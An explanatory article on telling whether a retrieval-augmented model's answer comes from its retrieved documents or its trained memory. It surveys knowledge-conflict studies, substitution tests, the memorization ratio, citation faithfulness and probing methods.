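# Did the answer come from the retrieved documents or from the model's memory?

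## What are the two sources of an answer, and why does it matter which was used?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Training on a very large body of text sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The weights stay fixed after training, and they hold a good deal of factual information, so a model given only the question "Who wrote Hamlet?" will answer "Shakespeare". Researchers call this store *parametric memory* ("parameters" is another word for weights), and some papers call it "prior" or "internal" knowledge. A model's answer to a question without any document is its *closed-book answer*. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes parametric memory as robust for commonsense patterns and fragile for rare facts and facts that change over time.

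The usual remedy is to supply documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search program looks for documents relevant to the question, and the system adds what it finds to the model's input along with the question. These documents are the *retrieved context*, or "the context". The model's weights do not change. A company can update the information available to its chatbot by editing a web page, which costs far less than retraining the model.

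Even when a model is given retrieved documents, nothing forces it to answer from them rather than from its weights. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) describes how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he had 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. No such rule existed, and the airline refused the refund but ended up liable for the misinformation. The chatbot's reply didn't show whether the error came from a document or from the weights. If a badly written page caused the error, the airline needed to fix that page, but rewriting it would have achieved little if the page was correct and the error came from the weights.

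### One question, four situations

An example from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, shows the difference between the two sources. The question is "Who did US fight in world war 1?", and according to the accompanying passage, the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917. The researchers changed only "Germany" to "Taiwan" in the passage, but the model still answered "Germany". Since the passage no longer contained that name, the answer must have come from the model's weights.

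The inference works because the two sources disagree. With the original passage, the closed-book answer is "Germany" and the passage also contains "Germany", so the model's output doesn't show which source it used. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote on her group's research, reports that conflicts are rare in the documents that real searches return, and that artificial test sets exaggerate their effect. This ambiguity is therefore probably common in ordinary use.

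Sometimes only the context contains the answer. For example, a model's training text may barely mention the war, and its closed-book answer may change from one attempt to the next. If it answers "Germany" once the original passage is in its input, the answer came from the passage. In other cases, only the model's memory contains the answer. If the name is deleted, the passage records a declaration of war on April 6, 1917, but not the enemy. A model that still answers "Germany" has drawn on its weights.

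Brink and colleagues built both single-source situations on a large scale from Wikipedia. They prompted each model in three ways to produce a name without the passage, and counted the name as known if any attempt succeeded. For known names, they had another model remove every mention from the passage; for unknown names, they left the mention in. The three models they tested, each with seven or eight billion weights, could recall roughly half of the names. Those models are small by 2026 standards, but the result means neither situation is unusual for models of that size.

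A single reply can also draw on both sources. If a user asks when the United States entered the war and against whom, and the passage supplied omits the country's name, the reply "April 6, 1917, against Germany" may take its date from the passage and its country from the weights. For this reason, *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for tracing a response back to parts of the context, lets the user select any continuous stretch of the response and trace it separately.

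### True, supported, caused

People who check an answer often confuse three questions: whether it is true, whether the documents support it, and whether the documents caused it. Truth depends on the world. Support depends on how the text of the answer relates to the text of the documents. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for support, taken from earlier work: put "According to the passage" in front of the statement and check whether the resulting sentence is true. "According to the passage, the United States fought Taiwan" passes if the passage has been altered to say so. Whether the documents caused the answer depends on what happened inside the model during that run.

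The war question is enough to pull the three apart.

| Passage | Answer, and how it arose | True? | Supported? | Caused by the passage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered, with "Taiwan" | "Taiwan", copied from the passage | No | Yes | Yes |
| Altered, with "Taiwan" | "Germany", from memory | Yes | No | No |
| Original, with "Germany" | "Germany", from memory | Yes | Yes | No |
| An account of American and British troops fighting side by side | "Britain", from a misreading of the passage | No | No | Yes |

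Developers of RAG systems usually want to catch any statement that the supplied documents contradict or do not support, even if it is true. They call such a statement a *RAG hallucination*, and "Germany" is one, given the Taiwan passage. "Britain" is the opposite case, in which the model misread its documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that in such cases a search for supporting passages may find nothing, but a search for causes should find the misread sentence, which someone correcting the error needs.

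When a model answers "Germany" from memory with the original passage in the input, the answer is right and the passage supports it. The source of the answer matters once the document changes. Suppose an airline cuts its refund window from 90 days to 30 and updates its page. A model that had been reading the page will now answer 30. A model that had been answering from its weights may well still answer 90, and no test the airline ran before the change would have distinguished the two. Brink and colleagues found that error rates rose by up to 70 percent when a model drew on the wrong source, although drawing on the right one did not guarantee a right answer.

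Checking whether documents support an answer cannot reveal this problem. If a different model had produced the same output, the same documents would support it, as Worledge and colleagues observe. The result of the check does not depend on the model, so it cannot show which source the model used. Worledge and colleagues call the search for supporting sources *corroborative attribution* and the search for sources that caused the answer *contributive attribution*. In their definition, a training document is a cause if the output would have differed had the model trained without it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply the idea to the context by testing whether the response becomes less probable when a passage is removed. Brink and colleagues apply it to the choice between the context as a whole and the weights.

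One way to test whether a passage caused an answer is to remove the passage. Removing the altered passage makes the answer "Taiwan" disappear, so the passage caused that answer. After the original passage is removed, the model still answers "Germany" from memory. The passage was therefore not necessary for the answer, but the model may still have used it while it was there. When the passage and the model's memory agree, neither reading the answer nor removing the passage shows which source the model used.

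Citations also don't reliably show which source the model used. Many systems make the model mark each sentence with the number of a passage, which looks like a record of where the sentence came from. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document is among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model answers "Berlin" to a question about the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced "Berlin" from its weights and then attached the nearest matching document, which the researchers call *post-rationalization*. In their experiment, up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful.

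Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They copied four words from an answer, appended them to a passage that the model had not cited, and ran the question again. In one case the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. When the four words were added to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. Citations moved in this way for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. The gap from the earlier study's 57 percent is partly due to the different model and partly to the scoring, since the earlier study counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared.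 Neither study's figures measure the share of answers that come from memory, and the Ledger answer may well have come from the Ledger article. But the experiment shows that a model can cite a passage because of a few matching words, so a citation that looks correct is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

### Kinds of conflict

The clash between Germany and Taiwan belongs to a larger family. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey, sort *knowledge conflicts* into three kinds:

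- Context-memory conflict, in which the context contradicts the model's parametric memory. The Taiwan passage is a case of it.
- Inter-context conflict, in which documents contradict each other, as when the original passage and the altered one both appear in the input.
- Intra-memory conflict, in which the weights yield different answers to different wordings of the same question: "Germany" when the question is whom the US fought, say, and "Japan" when it is who America's enemy was in 1917.

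The scheme is still in use. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) adopts it to classify conflicts between an agent's stored memories and its written procedures. The question of whether an answer came from the documents or the weights concerns context-memory conflict, which Xu and colleagues describe as the most extensively studied kind.

Retrieved documents and the model's memory can conflict for two reasons, which call for opposite responses. If the world has changed since training, the documents are right and the model's memory is out of date. If someone has planted a falsehood in the documents, the model's memory is right. A model that always followed the documents would correctly apply a new refund rule, but it would also repeat a false report of a war with Taiwan.

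Xu and colleagues warn that a conflict exists only relative to a particular model. The Taiwan passage doesn't contradict a model that has no answer of its own, so researchers have to select test cases separately for each model. Intra-memory conflict, which *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes mainly to contradictions in the training data, makes this harder because the closed-book answer then depends on the wording of the question. In that case, a single closed-book question is a poor measure of what the weights hold, which is a good reason to use several prompts, as Brink and colleagues did.

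### The parts of the model that matter

Much of the research looks for traces of the source inside the model, and a reader needs a little anatomy to follow it. A model first splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. For every token in its vocabulary it computes the probability that this token comes next. The program picks one, appends it to the text, and starts over. For a question with documents, the step that Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe comes, in shortened notation, to

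$$r_i \sim p(\,\cdot \mid C, Q, R_{<i})$$

where $r_i$ is the next token of the response, *C* stands for all the tokens of the context, *Q* for those of the question, and $R_{<i}$ for the part of the response that the model has already produced. Everything sits in one sequence, and what comes out is a token with no label of origin. With the altered passage a model might give "Taiwan" a probability of 0.5 and "Germany" 0.4. The reader sees "Taiwan" and has no idea how close the other answer came.

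Most current language models share a design called the transformer, a stack of *layers* (32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B). For each token position the model holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running sum the *residual stream*. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) gives a compact account of the two kinds of component that write to it. *Attention heads* read the vectors at the current position and at all earlier ones, and so carry information from one place in the text to another. *Feed-forward layers* read and update a single position:

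$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \mathrm{FFN}(h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the vector at position *i*.

The word "Taiwan", which appears early in the input, can therefore reach the position where the answer begins only through attention. *ReDeEP* (2024), a paper on detecting RAG hallucinations, describes *copying heads*, attention heads that tend to reproduce the tokens they read. Feed-forward layers are usually thought to store parametric memory. Zhang and colleagues review evidence that these layers work like a table of keys and values, in which a pattern in the stream triggers the addition of an associated fact. They caution, however, that the division between attention for context and feed-forward layers for memory has exceptions. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the feed-forward neurons it examined without changing the predictions much, which is evidence against locating a model's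 knowledge only in those layers.

At the last layer, *L*, the model normalizes the vector (LN), multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

$$y = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

The *logit lens* applies the same operation to the vector $h_\ell$ from an earlier layer $\ell$, so that a researcher reads a middle layer as if it were the last:

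$$y_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) explains that the method is reasonable because the stream is a sum of the layers' contributions and the step from stream to scores is approximately linear. On the altered passage, the lens might show "Germany" ahead at layer 20 and "Taiwan" ahead at layer 30, which would suggest that memory supplied a candidate before the context overrode it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) credits the method to a 2020 post by nostalgebraist. It also describes a later refinement, the *tuned lens*, which applies a learned correction before the unembedding matrix and gives better-calibrated readings of the middle layers.

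A lens can only display tokens, and "this answer came from the passage" is not a token. To look for a property like that, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the property from the model's internal activations, such as the vectors in the residual stream. The simplest one that Brink and colleagues tried is

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}h_L + b)$$

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, to serve as the probability that the answer came from memory. Course notes from the Bau Lab list two drawbacks of probes: they need a set of labels chosen in advance, and their results may not reflect how the model works on its original task. The need for labels is awkward here. To train a probe for the source of an answer, a researcher must already have a supply of answers whose source is certain, and the ordinary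 case, in which the document and the weights agree on Germany, cannot provide them.

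## How does planting a false fact in a document reveal the source?

To be certain where an answer came from, a researcher can change the document so that it contradicts what the model memorized. Longpre and colleagues wrote a program that does this for whole sets of questions, and it produced the Taiwan passage. Researchers were still building on the program's design in 2026.

### The procedure

The program needs questions that come with a passage containing the answer. The main supply was Natural Questions, a collection of queries that people had typed into Google, paired with Wikipedia passages. The test then runs in five steps:

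1. Give the model each question with its original passage, and keep only the questions that it answers correctly.
2. Find the answer in the passage and check that it is a named entity: a person, date, number, organization or place. Standard software for recognizing names does this. Drop every other question.
3. Replace every mention of the answer in the passage with a substitute.
4. Ask the same question again, this time with the altered passage.
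5. Sort the reply into one of three classes: the *original* answer, the *substitute*, or some *other* answer.

As in the Taiwan example, the original answer suggests that the model used its weights, and the substitute suggests that it used the passage. Step 3 must not miss any mention, because the model could copy a "Germany" left in the passage.

### Four kinds of substitute

Longpre and colleagues illustrate their four rules for choosing a substitute with the question "Who do you meet at the gates of heaven?" and a passage in which Saint Peter guards the gates. They also had people rate 80 to 100 passages of each kind for fluency and correctness. Raters judged fluency by whether the new name fitted the sentence grammatically. To judge correctness, they read the question and the altered passage and marked the words that answered the question. The passage passed if they marked the substitute.

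| Substitute | In place of "Saint Peter" | What it tests | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original passage) | Saint Peter | Baseline | 98% | 91% |
| Alias: another name for the same answer | Simon Peter | Stability when nothing conflicts | 86% | 80% |
| Same type, from the same question set | Mary Quant | An ordinary conflict | 84% | 82% |
| Different type | the United Nations | Response to nonsense | 16% | not rated |
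| Same type, chosen by popularity | John Wayne | Whether a famous substitute wins more often | 98% | 87% |

The alias rule creates no conflict, since "Simon Peter" and "Saint Peter" are both correct. Even so, the model gave a third answer at least 15 percent of the time, to questions it had just answered correctly. Some of the changes in the model's answers after a substitution therefore come from instability rather than a conflict between the document and its memory.

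Substitutes of a different type had their strongest effect on numbers and dates. When the researchers replaced a number or date with a name, the model still gave the original answer at least 83 percent of the time on questions that came from its training set or resembled it. To test the popularity rule, they sorted people into five groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. The model adopted more popular substitutes more often on familiar questions, but popularity predicted little on questions whose answers had never appeared in training.

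### The memorization ratio

The usual summary of such a test is the *memorization ratio*. Write $p_o$ for the share of replies that give the original answer and $p_s$ for the share that give the substitute. The ratio is then

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Suppose a model gives the original answer to 20 of 100 questions, the substitute to 50, and something else to 30. The ratio is 20 / (20 + 50), or about 0.29, which leaves out the 30 other replies. A model that gave the original answer twice, the substitute five times and something else 93 times would also score 0.29, although it mostly failed to answer from either source.

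The share of "other" replies can be large. In the 2021 experiments, one reader gave the original answer in 17 percent of its replies and the substitute in 47 percent. The ratio counts only those two groups, so it comes to 27 percent and excludes the remaining 36 percent of replies.

Longpre and colleagues looked at 40 of these other replies to same-type substitutions. Nineteen appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, one substitution gave "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" (actually "the crazy chicken"), and the model answered "the oiled bird". Three were the original answer in a different form, such as "the astros" for "the Houston Astros", which the strict string comparison had rejected. Five were variants of the substitute. The rest were mostly other phrases from the passage, some of them valid answers.

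More than half of the replies in this small sample did not repeat the passage, and the wrong inventions among them presumably came partly from the model's weights. If half of the 30 other replies in the invented example also came from the weights, memory would have supplied 35 answers instead of 20, and the ratio would be 0.41. Because the ratio measures only how often a model repeats one particular remembered answer, it can understate how often the model ignores its documents.

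### What the 2021 experiments found

Longpre and colleagues ran most of their tests on T5, a text-generating model from Google that they *fine-tuned* (trained further) to answer a question from a single retrieved passage. After a same-type substitution, T5 readers fine-tuned on Natural Questions still returned the original answer up to 20 percent of the time. Readers fine-tuned on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so up to 75 percent of the time. The rates were highest on questions from the training set and on similar questions.

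On familiar questions, the memorization ratio also rose with model size, from under 15 percent for the smallest T5, with 60 million weights, to at least 50 percent for the largest, with 11 billion. The ratio was higher for readers that had often received passages without the answer during fine-tuning, because they learned to answer without relying on the passages. Models that can only copy a stretch of the passage had a ratio near zero, as expected, but they still picked a wrong stretch at least 15 percent of the time on questions they had answered correctly before the false fact was planted.

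These percentages come from older, small models, each fine-tuned on one set of questions, and don't show how current models behave. They were also easy to change. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on test questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1 to 1.9 percent. Accuracy on unaltered NewsQA questions, which this reader had not trained on, rose from 21.4 to 25.8 percent.

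A drop in a model's confidence could be a sign that the document contradicts its memory. Longpre and colleagues compared the model's confidence on each question before and after the substitution. On questions from the Natural Questions training set, confidence was lower after the substitution in 74 percent of cases, where 50 percent would mean no relation. It fell most often, in 87 percent of cases, when the model gave neither the original nor the substituted answer. It fell in only 63 percent of cases when the model returned the original answer from memory, so the signal was weakest for replies that ignored the document.

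### Altering some or all of many documents

Retrieval systems usually give the model several documents. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the test with up to 100 passages per question. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a reader built on T5 that encodes each passage separately and then uses them all to write the answer.

When Chen and colleagues altered every passage that contained the answer, the reader rarely answered from memory. Its memorization ratio was 3.6 percent on Natural Questions and 8.5 percent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, compared with 14.1 and 34.8 percent for the same kind of reader trained and run with one passage. They attribute the difference to training, where a reader learns to rely on its documents if they nearly always contain the answer. At least one of 100 retrieved passages contains the right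 answer almost 90 percent of the time, whereas a single passage contains it about half the time on Natural Questions.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, between 2 and 15 percent of answers still matched the original after every passage had changed. To find out why, they separated questions whose answers had appeared during fine-tuning from questions whose answers had not. On Natural Questions, the ratio was 4.1 percent for the first group and 0.45 percent for the second. Most of what the test had counted as parametric memory therefore came from fine-tuning on similar questions, and little came from the model's original, much larger training text. This also helps explain the high figures of 2021, which came largely from familiar questions.

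Chen and colleagues then altered only some of the passages, as if only some sources had been updated after a news event. When they altered a random half, the reader gave the original answer in 52 percent of cases and the substitute in 25 percent on Natural Questions, and in 59 and 15 percent on TriviaQA. Because the original answer was still in the context, a reply of "Germany" could have come from either the passages or memory. But the passages supported both answers equally and the reader still favored the original, which Chen and colleagues attribute to parametric memory.

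The absurdity of some random names does not account for the imbalance between original and substitute answers. One substitution gave "Heartbreak Hotel" as the team that the Lions had played on Thanksgiving, and the reader might have preferred passages that made sense. Chen and colleagues tested this by drawing substitutes from answers that people had judged correct under another reading of the same question. The split was 51 percent original and 28 percent substitute, close to the 52 and 25 percent for random names on the same questions.

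In another variant, they left the name in place and negated the sentence, so that "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" became "the 1995 Bills did not win the AFC East". Given one passage with every sentence containing the answer negated, the reader still gave the original answer, such as "1995", in 75 percent of cases. The source of this serious error is unclear, because the reader may have remembered the year or copied it from the passage without accounting for the "not". A substitute answer would distinguish the two sources, but negation doesn't supply one.

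Confidence was again little help, and Chen and colleagues concluded that it cannot be used to identify knowledge conflicts. When they altered all the passages, the reader's confidence in the correct answer fell in 52 percent of Natural Questions cases, hardly more than the 48 percent when they altered only a quarter of them. On TriviaQA the figures were 74 and 62 percent.

### Eliciting the model's answer first

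Replacing a name in a passage may leave other details that point to the original answer. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a collection of 99,094 altered passages for training models to follow their documents, includes an example. A program replaced "Chicago" with "Amritsar" throughout an actor's biography, which now says he was born in "Amritsar, Illinois" and mentions "the Amritsar White Sox". The quality checks confirm that the new name is present and the old one is gone, but not that the passage makes sense, a limitation that Ju and colleagues acknowledge.

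Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, argued that this flaw distorts the result. In one of their examples the altered evidence makes London the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C.". The model may be stubborn, or it may have noticed that the sentence is garbled. To separate the two, they replaced word-level editing with a different design:

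1. Ask the model the question without any document, and have it give its answer together with the background that supports it. To "What is the capital of Kingdom of France?" a model answers "Paris", with a paragraph on the city's location and royal history.
2. Choose a contrary answer of the same type, such as "Néma", and have ChatGPT write a fresh passage in support of it. The passage in this case puts the royal palace and the seat of government in Néma.
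3. Use a separate model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, to check that each passage really supports its answer. On 200 examples that the researchers also judged by hand, it was right 99 percent of the time.
4. Show the model its own background paragraph and ask again. If the answer changes, discard the question, because the memory was not firm.

The first step fixes a weakness in the 2021 procedure, which never checked what the model would answer without the passage. The planted fact also no longer has to be false; it only has to contradict the model's answer. Xie and colleagues keep questions that the model gets wrong, since a wrong answer also comes from the model's memory. For example, one model named Martin Ransohoff as the producer of the film *The Cardinal*, so the contradicting passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

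When given these coherent passages, the models mostly stopped giving the answers they had kept giving under word substitution. Any ratio therefore means little until we know how much of a measured preference for memory is a reaction to clumsy editing. A coherent passage can still be implausible, as a fluent one naming Néma as the capital of France would be. For this reason, *Task Matters* (2025) grades its contradicting texts by plausibility. If a model's remembered answer is that a boulder from an asteroid cut the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, the pull of Mars's gravity is a plausible alternative and a dance party is an implausible one.

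The stricter design has drawbacks. Of 14,267 questions about people, places and works, 9,544 passed all the checks for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B, an open model. Each model is therefore tested on a different set of questions, which favors facts it has memorized firmly. Xie and colleagues also made the final test multiple choice, with the remembered answer, the contrary answer and "uncertain" as options. This prevents replies like "the astros", but it puts the remembered answer in the input. Although the passage still doesn't support "Paris", a model can now pick that name from the options instead of producing it from its weights.

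### Training a model to give both answers

If altered passages can expose the source of an answer, they can also serve as training material for a model that declares it. Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022), in *DisentQA*, fine-tuned T5 to write two answers to every question, a contextual one and a parametric one. For the question of which country borders both Belarus and Romania, the training data contained four versions:

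| Context | Contextual answer | Parametric answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage about Ukraine | Ukraine | Ukraine |
| Same passage with "Brazil" in place of "Ukraine" | Brazil | Ukraine |
| Empty | Unanswerable | Ukraine |
| Unrelated passage | Unanswerable | Ukraine |

The two answers should differ on altered passages. After training on all four versions, they were identical in only 18 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent when training left out the empty and unrelated contexts, and almost all cases when it left out the altered passages. The model trained on all four versions also followed altered passages better than a model trained only on original passages, with 85 percent of its contextual answers correct compared with 67 percent.

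The label "parametric" is less trustworthy than these results suggest. An answer that came purely from the weights would not depend on the passage, but the parametric answer was correct 31 percent of the time with an empty context, 45 percent with an altered passage and 75 percent with the original one. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that the model picks up hints from the altered text. They also found that the model sometimes gave the passage's answer as the parametric one, and sometimes gave the remembered answer as the contextual one. When a passage named Robert Remak in place of Sigmund Freud as the founder of psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both answers. When a passage put Ben Savage in *Pirates of the Caribbean*, the model gave Johnny Depp as both.

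Fine-tuning affected these results too. With an empty context, the parametric answer was right only 7 percent of the time on questions whose answers were not in the training set, so much of the apparent memory was repetition of training answers. The design is useful for showing a user that two answers exist, but it doesn't prove which source produced either one, because the model generates even the "parametric" answer with the passage in its context.

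### Facts the model never knew, and facts on which both sources agree

In the 2021 procedure, a model qualifies for the test by answering correctly with the original passage in front of it. A model that never learned whom the United States fought can qualify by reading "Germany" in the passage, then answer "Taiwan" when that name is substituted. The model appears to favor the passage over its memory, even though it had no memory of the answer.

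This can distort the ratio badly. Suppose a model knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and falls back on memory for half of those. It gives the original answer 20 times and the substitute 80 times, for a ratio of 0.20. On the 40 questions where a real conflict existed, the ratio was 0.50. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that some small models that appeared to follow false statements about who wrote certain books couldn't name a single author without them. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), models kept agreeing with altered passages more than 70 percent of the time on facts they knew weakly or not at all, but quickly rejected them on facts they knew well. Asking a closed-book question before the test, as Xie and colleagues do, removes most of the problem. Ju and colleagues' program alters passages without first testing what any model knows, so its conflicts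 are only presumed.

These tests also use a narrow selection of questions. Ju and colleagues had to discard some question-passage pairs, 64 percent of them because the software could not match the answer to a named entity. Many of those answers were descriptive phrases, common nouns, or a plain yes or no. Chen and colleagues lost 70 to 80 percent of Natural Questions by keeping only entity answers that their reader model had got right. People often want a chatbot to explain something, such as why a refund policy changed, and that kind of answer has no single name to replace.

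Even a perfect test of this kind identifies the source only when the passage and the model's memory conflict, as Ju and colleagues observe. To apply its results to the ordinary case, where the two agree, researchers have to assume that the model treats original passages as it treats altered ones. That assumption is doubtful because Aharoni and colleagues' model was more accurate on altered passages than on original ones (85 against 78 percent). They suspect that it had learned to recognize the slightly unnatural text that substitution produces. A probe trained on the same passages could learn to do the same, and it would then detect edited text instead of the source of the answer.

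## Do models follow the document or their memory when the two disagree?

Researchers have reported opposite results. In the 2021 substitution tests, models often kept the answer they had memorized, while later studies found models that accepted almost any document. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests, which vary in how convincing the contrary text is, whether the context also supports the remembered answer, and what instructions the model receives.

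### One contrary text, or texts on both sides

In 2023, Xie and colleagues found that the same eight models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, could follow either the document or their memory. When given only two coherent passages that contradicted their closed-book answers, ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always switched, with memorization ratios of 3.7 and 8.9 percent. The researchers also read 50 cases in which a model kept its answer despite a single contrary passage. Most involved common sense that is hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the answer.

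The models behaved differently once the researchers added passages supporting the remembered answer. The table gives the memorization ratio for three of the models on questions about people, places and works.

| Passages for the remembered answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
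| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 62.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.9% |

All three models moved toward the side with more passages. GPT-4 also leaned heavily toward its own answer, keeping it half the time even when two passages contradicted it and only one supported it. Xie and colleagues call this lean *confirmation bias*. But with one passage on each side, ChatGPT chose the contrary answer more often than its own.

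Other features of the test may have strengthened the preference for memory. Each model wrote the first supporting passage itself, while ChatGPT wrote the contrary one, so GPT-4 may have favored a familiar style as well as the fact it remembered. For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than which fact they supported. The ratio for Google's PaLM 2 was 38.6 percent when the supporting passage came first and 72.2 percent when it came second. For the smallest Llama 2, it rose from 33.3 to 82.8 percent, while GPT-4's hardly changed.

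In the two-sided test, as in Chen and colleagues' test with half the passages altered, the context contained the remembered answer. The test therefore shows which of two documents a model follows, and the model's memory may have supplied only the preference between them. Such disagreements between documents may be common, though. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites a measurement by Yuan and colleagues in which 57 percent of web queries returned paragraphs that contradicted each other. This is compatible with Augenstein's report that retrieved documents rarely contradict a model's memory, because two documents can contradict each other about something the model never learned.

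### The same fact in different tasks

Xie and colleagues always told the model to answer from the evidence. In *Task Matters*, Kaiser Sun, Fan Bai and Mark Dredze kept the facts and passages the same and changed the task.

They first tested what each model remembered. They showed it a question with one possible answer at a time and asked, in several wordings, whether that answer was correct. They kept a question only if the model accepted one answer every time and rejected the others. This left 177 questions for OLMo2-7B, a small open model, and 7,250 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, a plausible passage that contradicted it, or an implausible passage that contradicted it. The plausible contradictions came from existing collections of questions with more than one acceptable answer, and GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones.

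One question asks for the most common occupation in a village called Kodimunai. Suppose the model's remembered answer is fishing, and the passage describes residents who work in IT, medicine and trading. The correct reply depends on the task:

- Copying: return the sentence in the passage that answers the question.
- Context only: answer from the passage alone. The correct reply is IT, medicine and trading.
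- Memory only: ignore the passage. The correct reply is fishing.
- Both sources: combine the passage with what the model knows. The correct reply names both answers.
- Retrieval: answer from two passages, one on each side. The correct reply again names both.

Every task except copying was multiple choice with four options. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, shows the pattern most clearly. Scores are percentages, with partial credit for copying.

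| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | The same, with an explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 78.4 | 79.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Context only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Memory only | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Conflict did not lower accuracy when the model only had to copy. It lowered accuracy in the context-only task, where the model should have ignored its memory, and lowered it even more in the memory-only task, where the model should have ignored the passage. GPT-5.2 had the same two weaknesses. Its context-only accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one. Its memory-only accuracy was 89.2 percent with an agreeing passage, 71.8 percent with an implausible one, and 33.7 percent with a plausible contradiction. A researcher who ran only one of these tasks would miss either GPT-5.2's overreliance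 on memory or its overreliance on the passage.

The drops in the context-only task don't measure the use of memory directly, because some of the errors under conflict are reading errors. A model that misreads the passage can still choose the correct option from memory when the passage and its memory agree, but not when they conflict.

The explanations in the fourth column are text added to the passage. In the Kodimunai example, the added text says that better education and nearby cities have drawn residents away from fishing into the professions. For Qwen2.5-14B, such explanations raised context-only accuracy from 70.2 to 85.5 percent and cut memory-only accuracy from 25.7 to 4.1 percent. Both changes occur because an explanation makes the model more likely to give the passage's answer, which is correct in the context-only task and wrong in the memory-only task. OLMo2-7B, however, did slightly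 worse on the context-only task with the explanations.

Explanations also make a passage longer, so the researchers ran a control that repeated the plain passage to match the length. Repetition also helped in the context-only task, and it drew models away from their memory less than the explanations did. So repeating a passage can increase its influence without adding any new reasons. If an operator's search returns five copies of the same press release, they would probably influence the model more than one copy would.

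In the retrieval task, models were instructed to give a reply that reflected all the passages. Four of the open models almost never did so. When one passage agreed with a model's memory and another plausible passage contradicted it, these models picked exactly the two correct options in at most 1.3 percent of cases.

### A document's claim against a user's claim

Besides the documents and its memory, a chatbot usually has a third source of information, the user. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families weigh a user's claim and a document's claim against their own knowledge. The test used multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge and school mathematics.

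Each question appeared in 13 versions. One had no claim, which gave the model's unaided answer. Four had a single claim, from a user or a document, that was right or wrong. The remaining eight had one claim from each, in every combination of right and wrong and in both orders. Li and colleagues then fitted a regression, which in slightly rearranged form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_P P+(\delta_U+\beta_U U_c)\,U+(\delta_D+\beta_D D_c)\,D$$

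Here *p* is the probability of a correct reply, and *P* is 1 if the model's unaided answer was correct. *U* is 1 if the user makes a claim, and $U_c$ is 1 if that claim is correct; *D* and $D_c$ are defined the same way for the document. A correct claim multiplies the odds of a correct reply by $e^{\delta_U+\beta_U}$ if it comes from the user and by $e^{\delta_D+\beta_D}$ if it comes from the document. For GPT-4o on everyday knowledge, these factors were about 7.9 for the user and 10.5 for the document, a ratio of 0.75. A correct unaided answer multiplied the odds by about 70.

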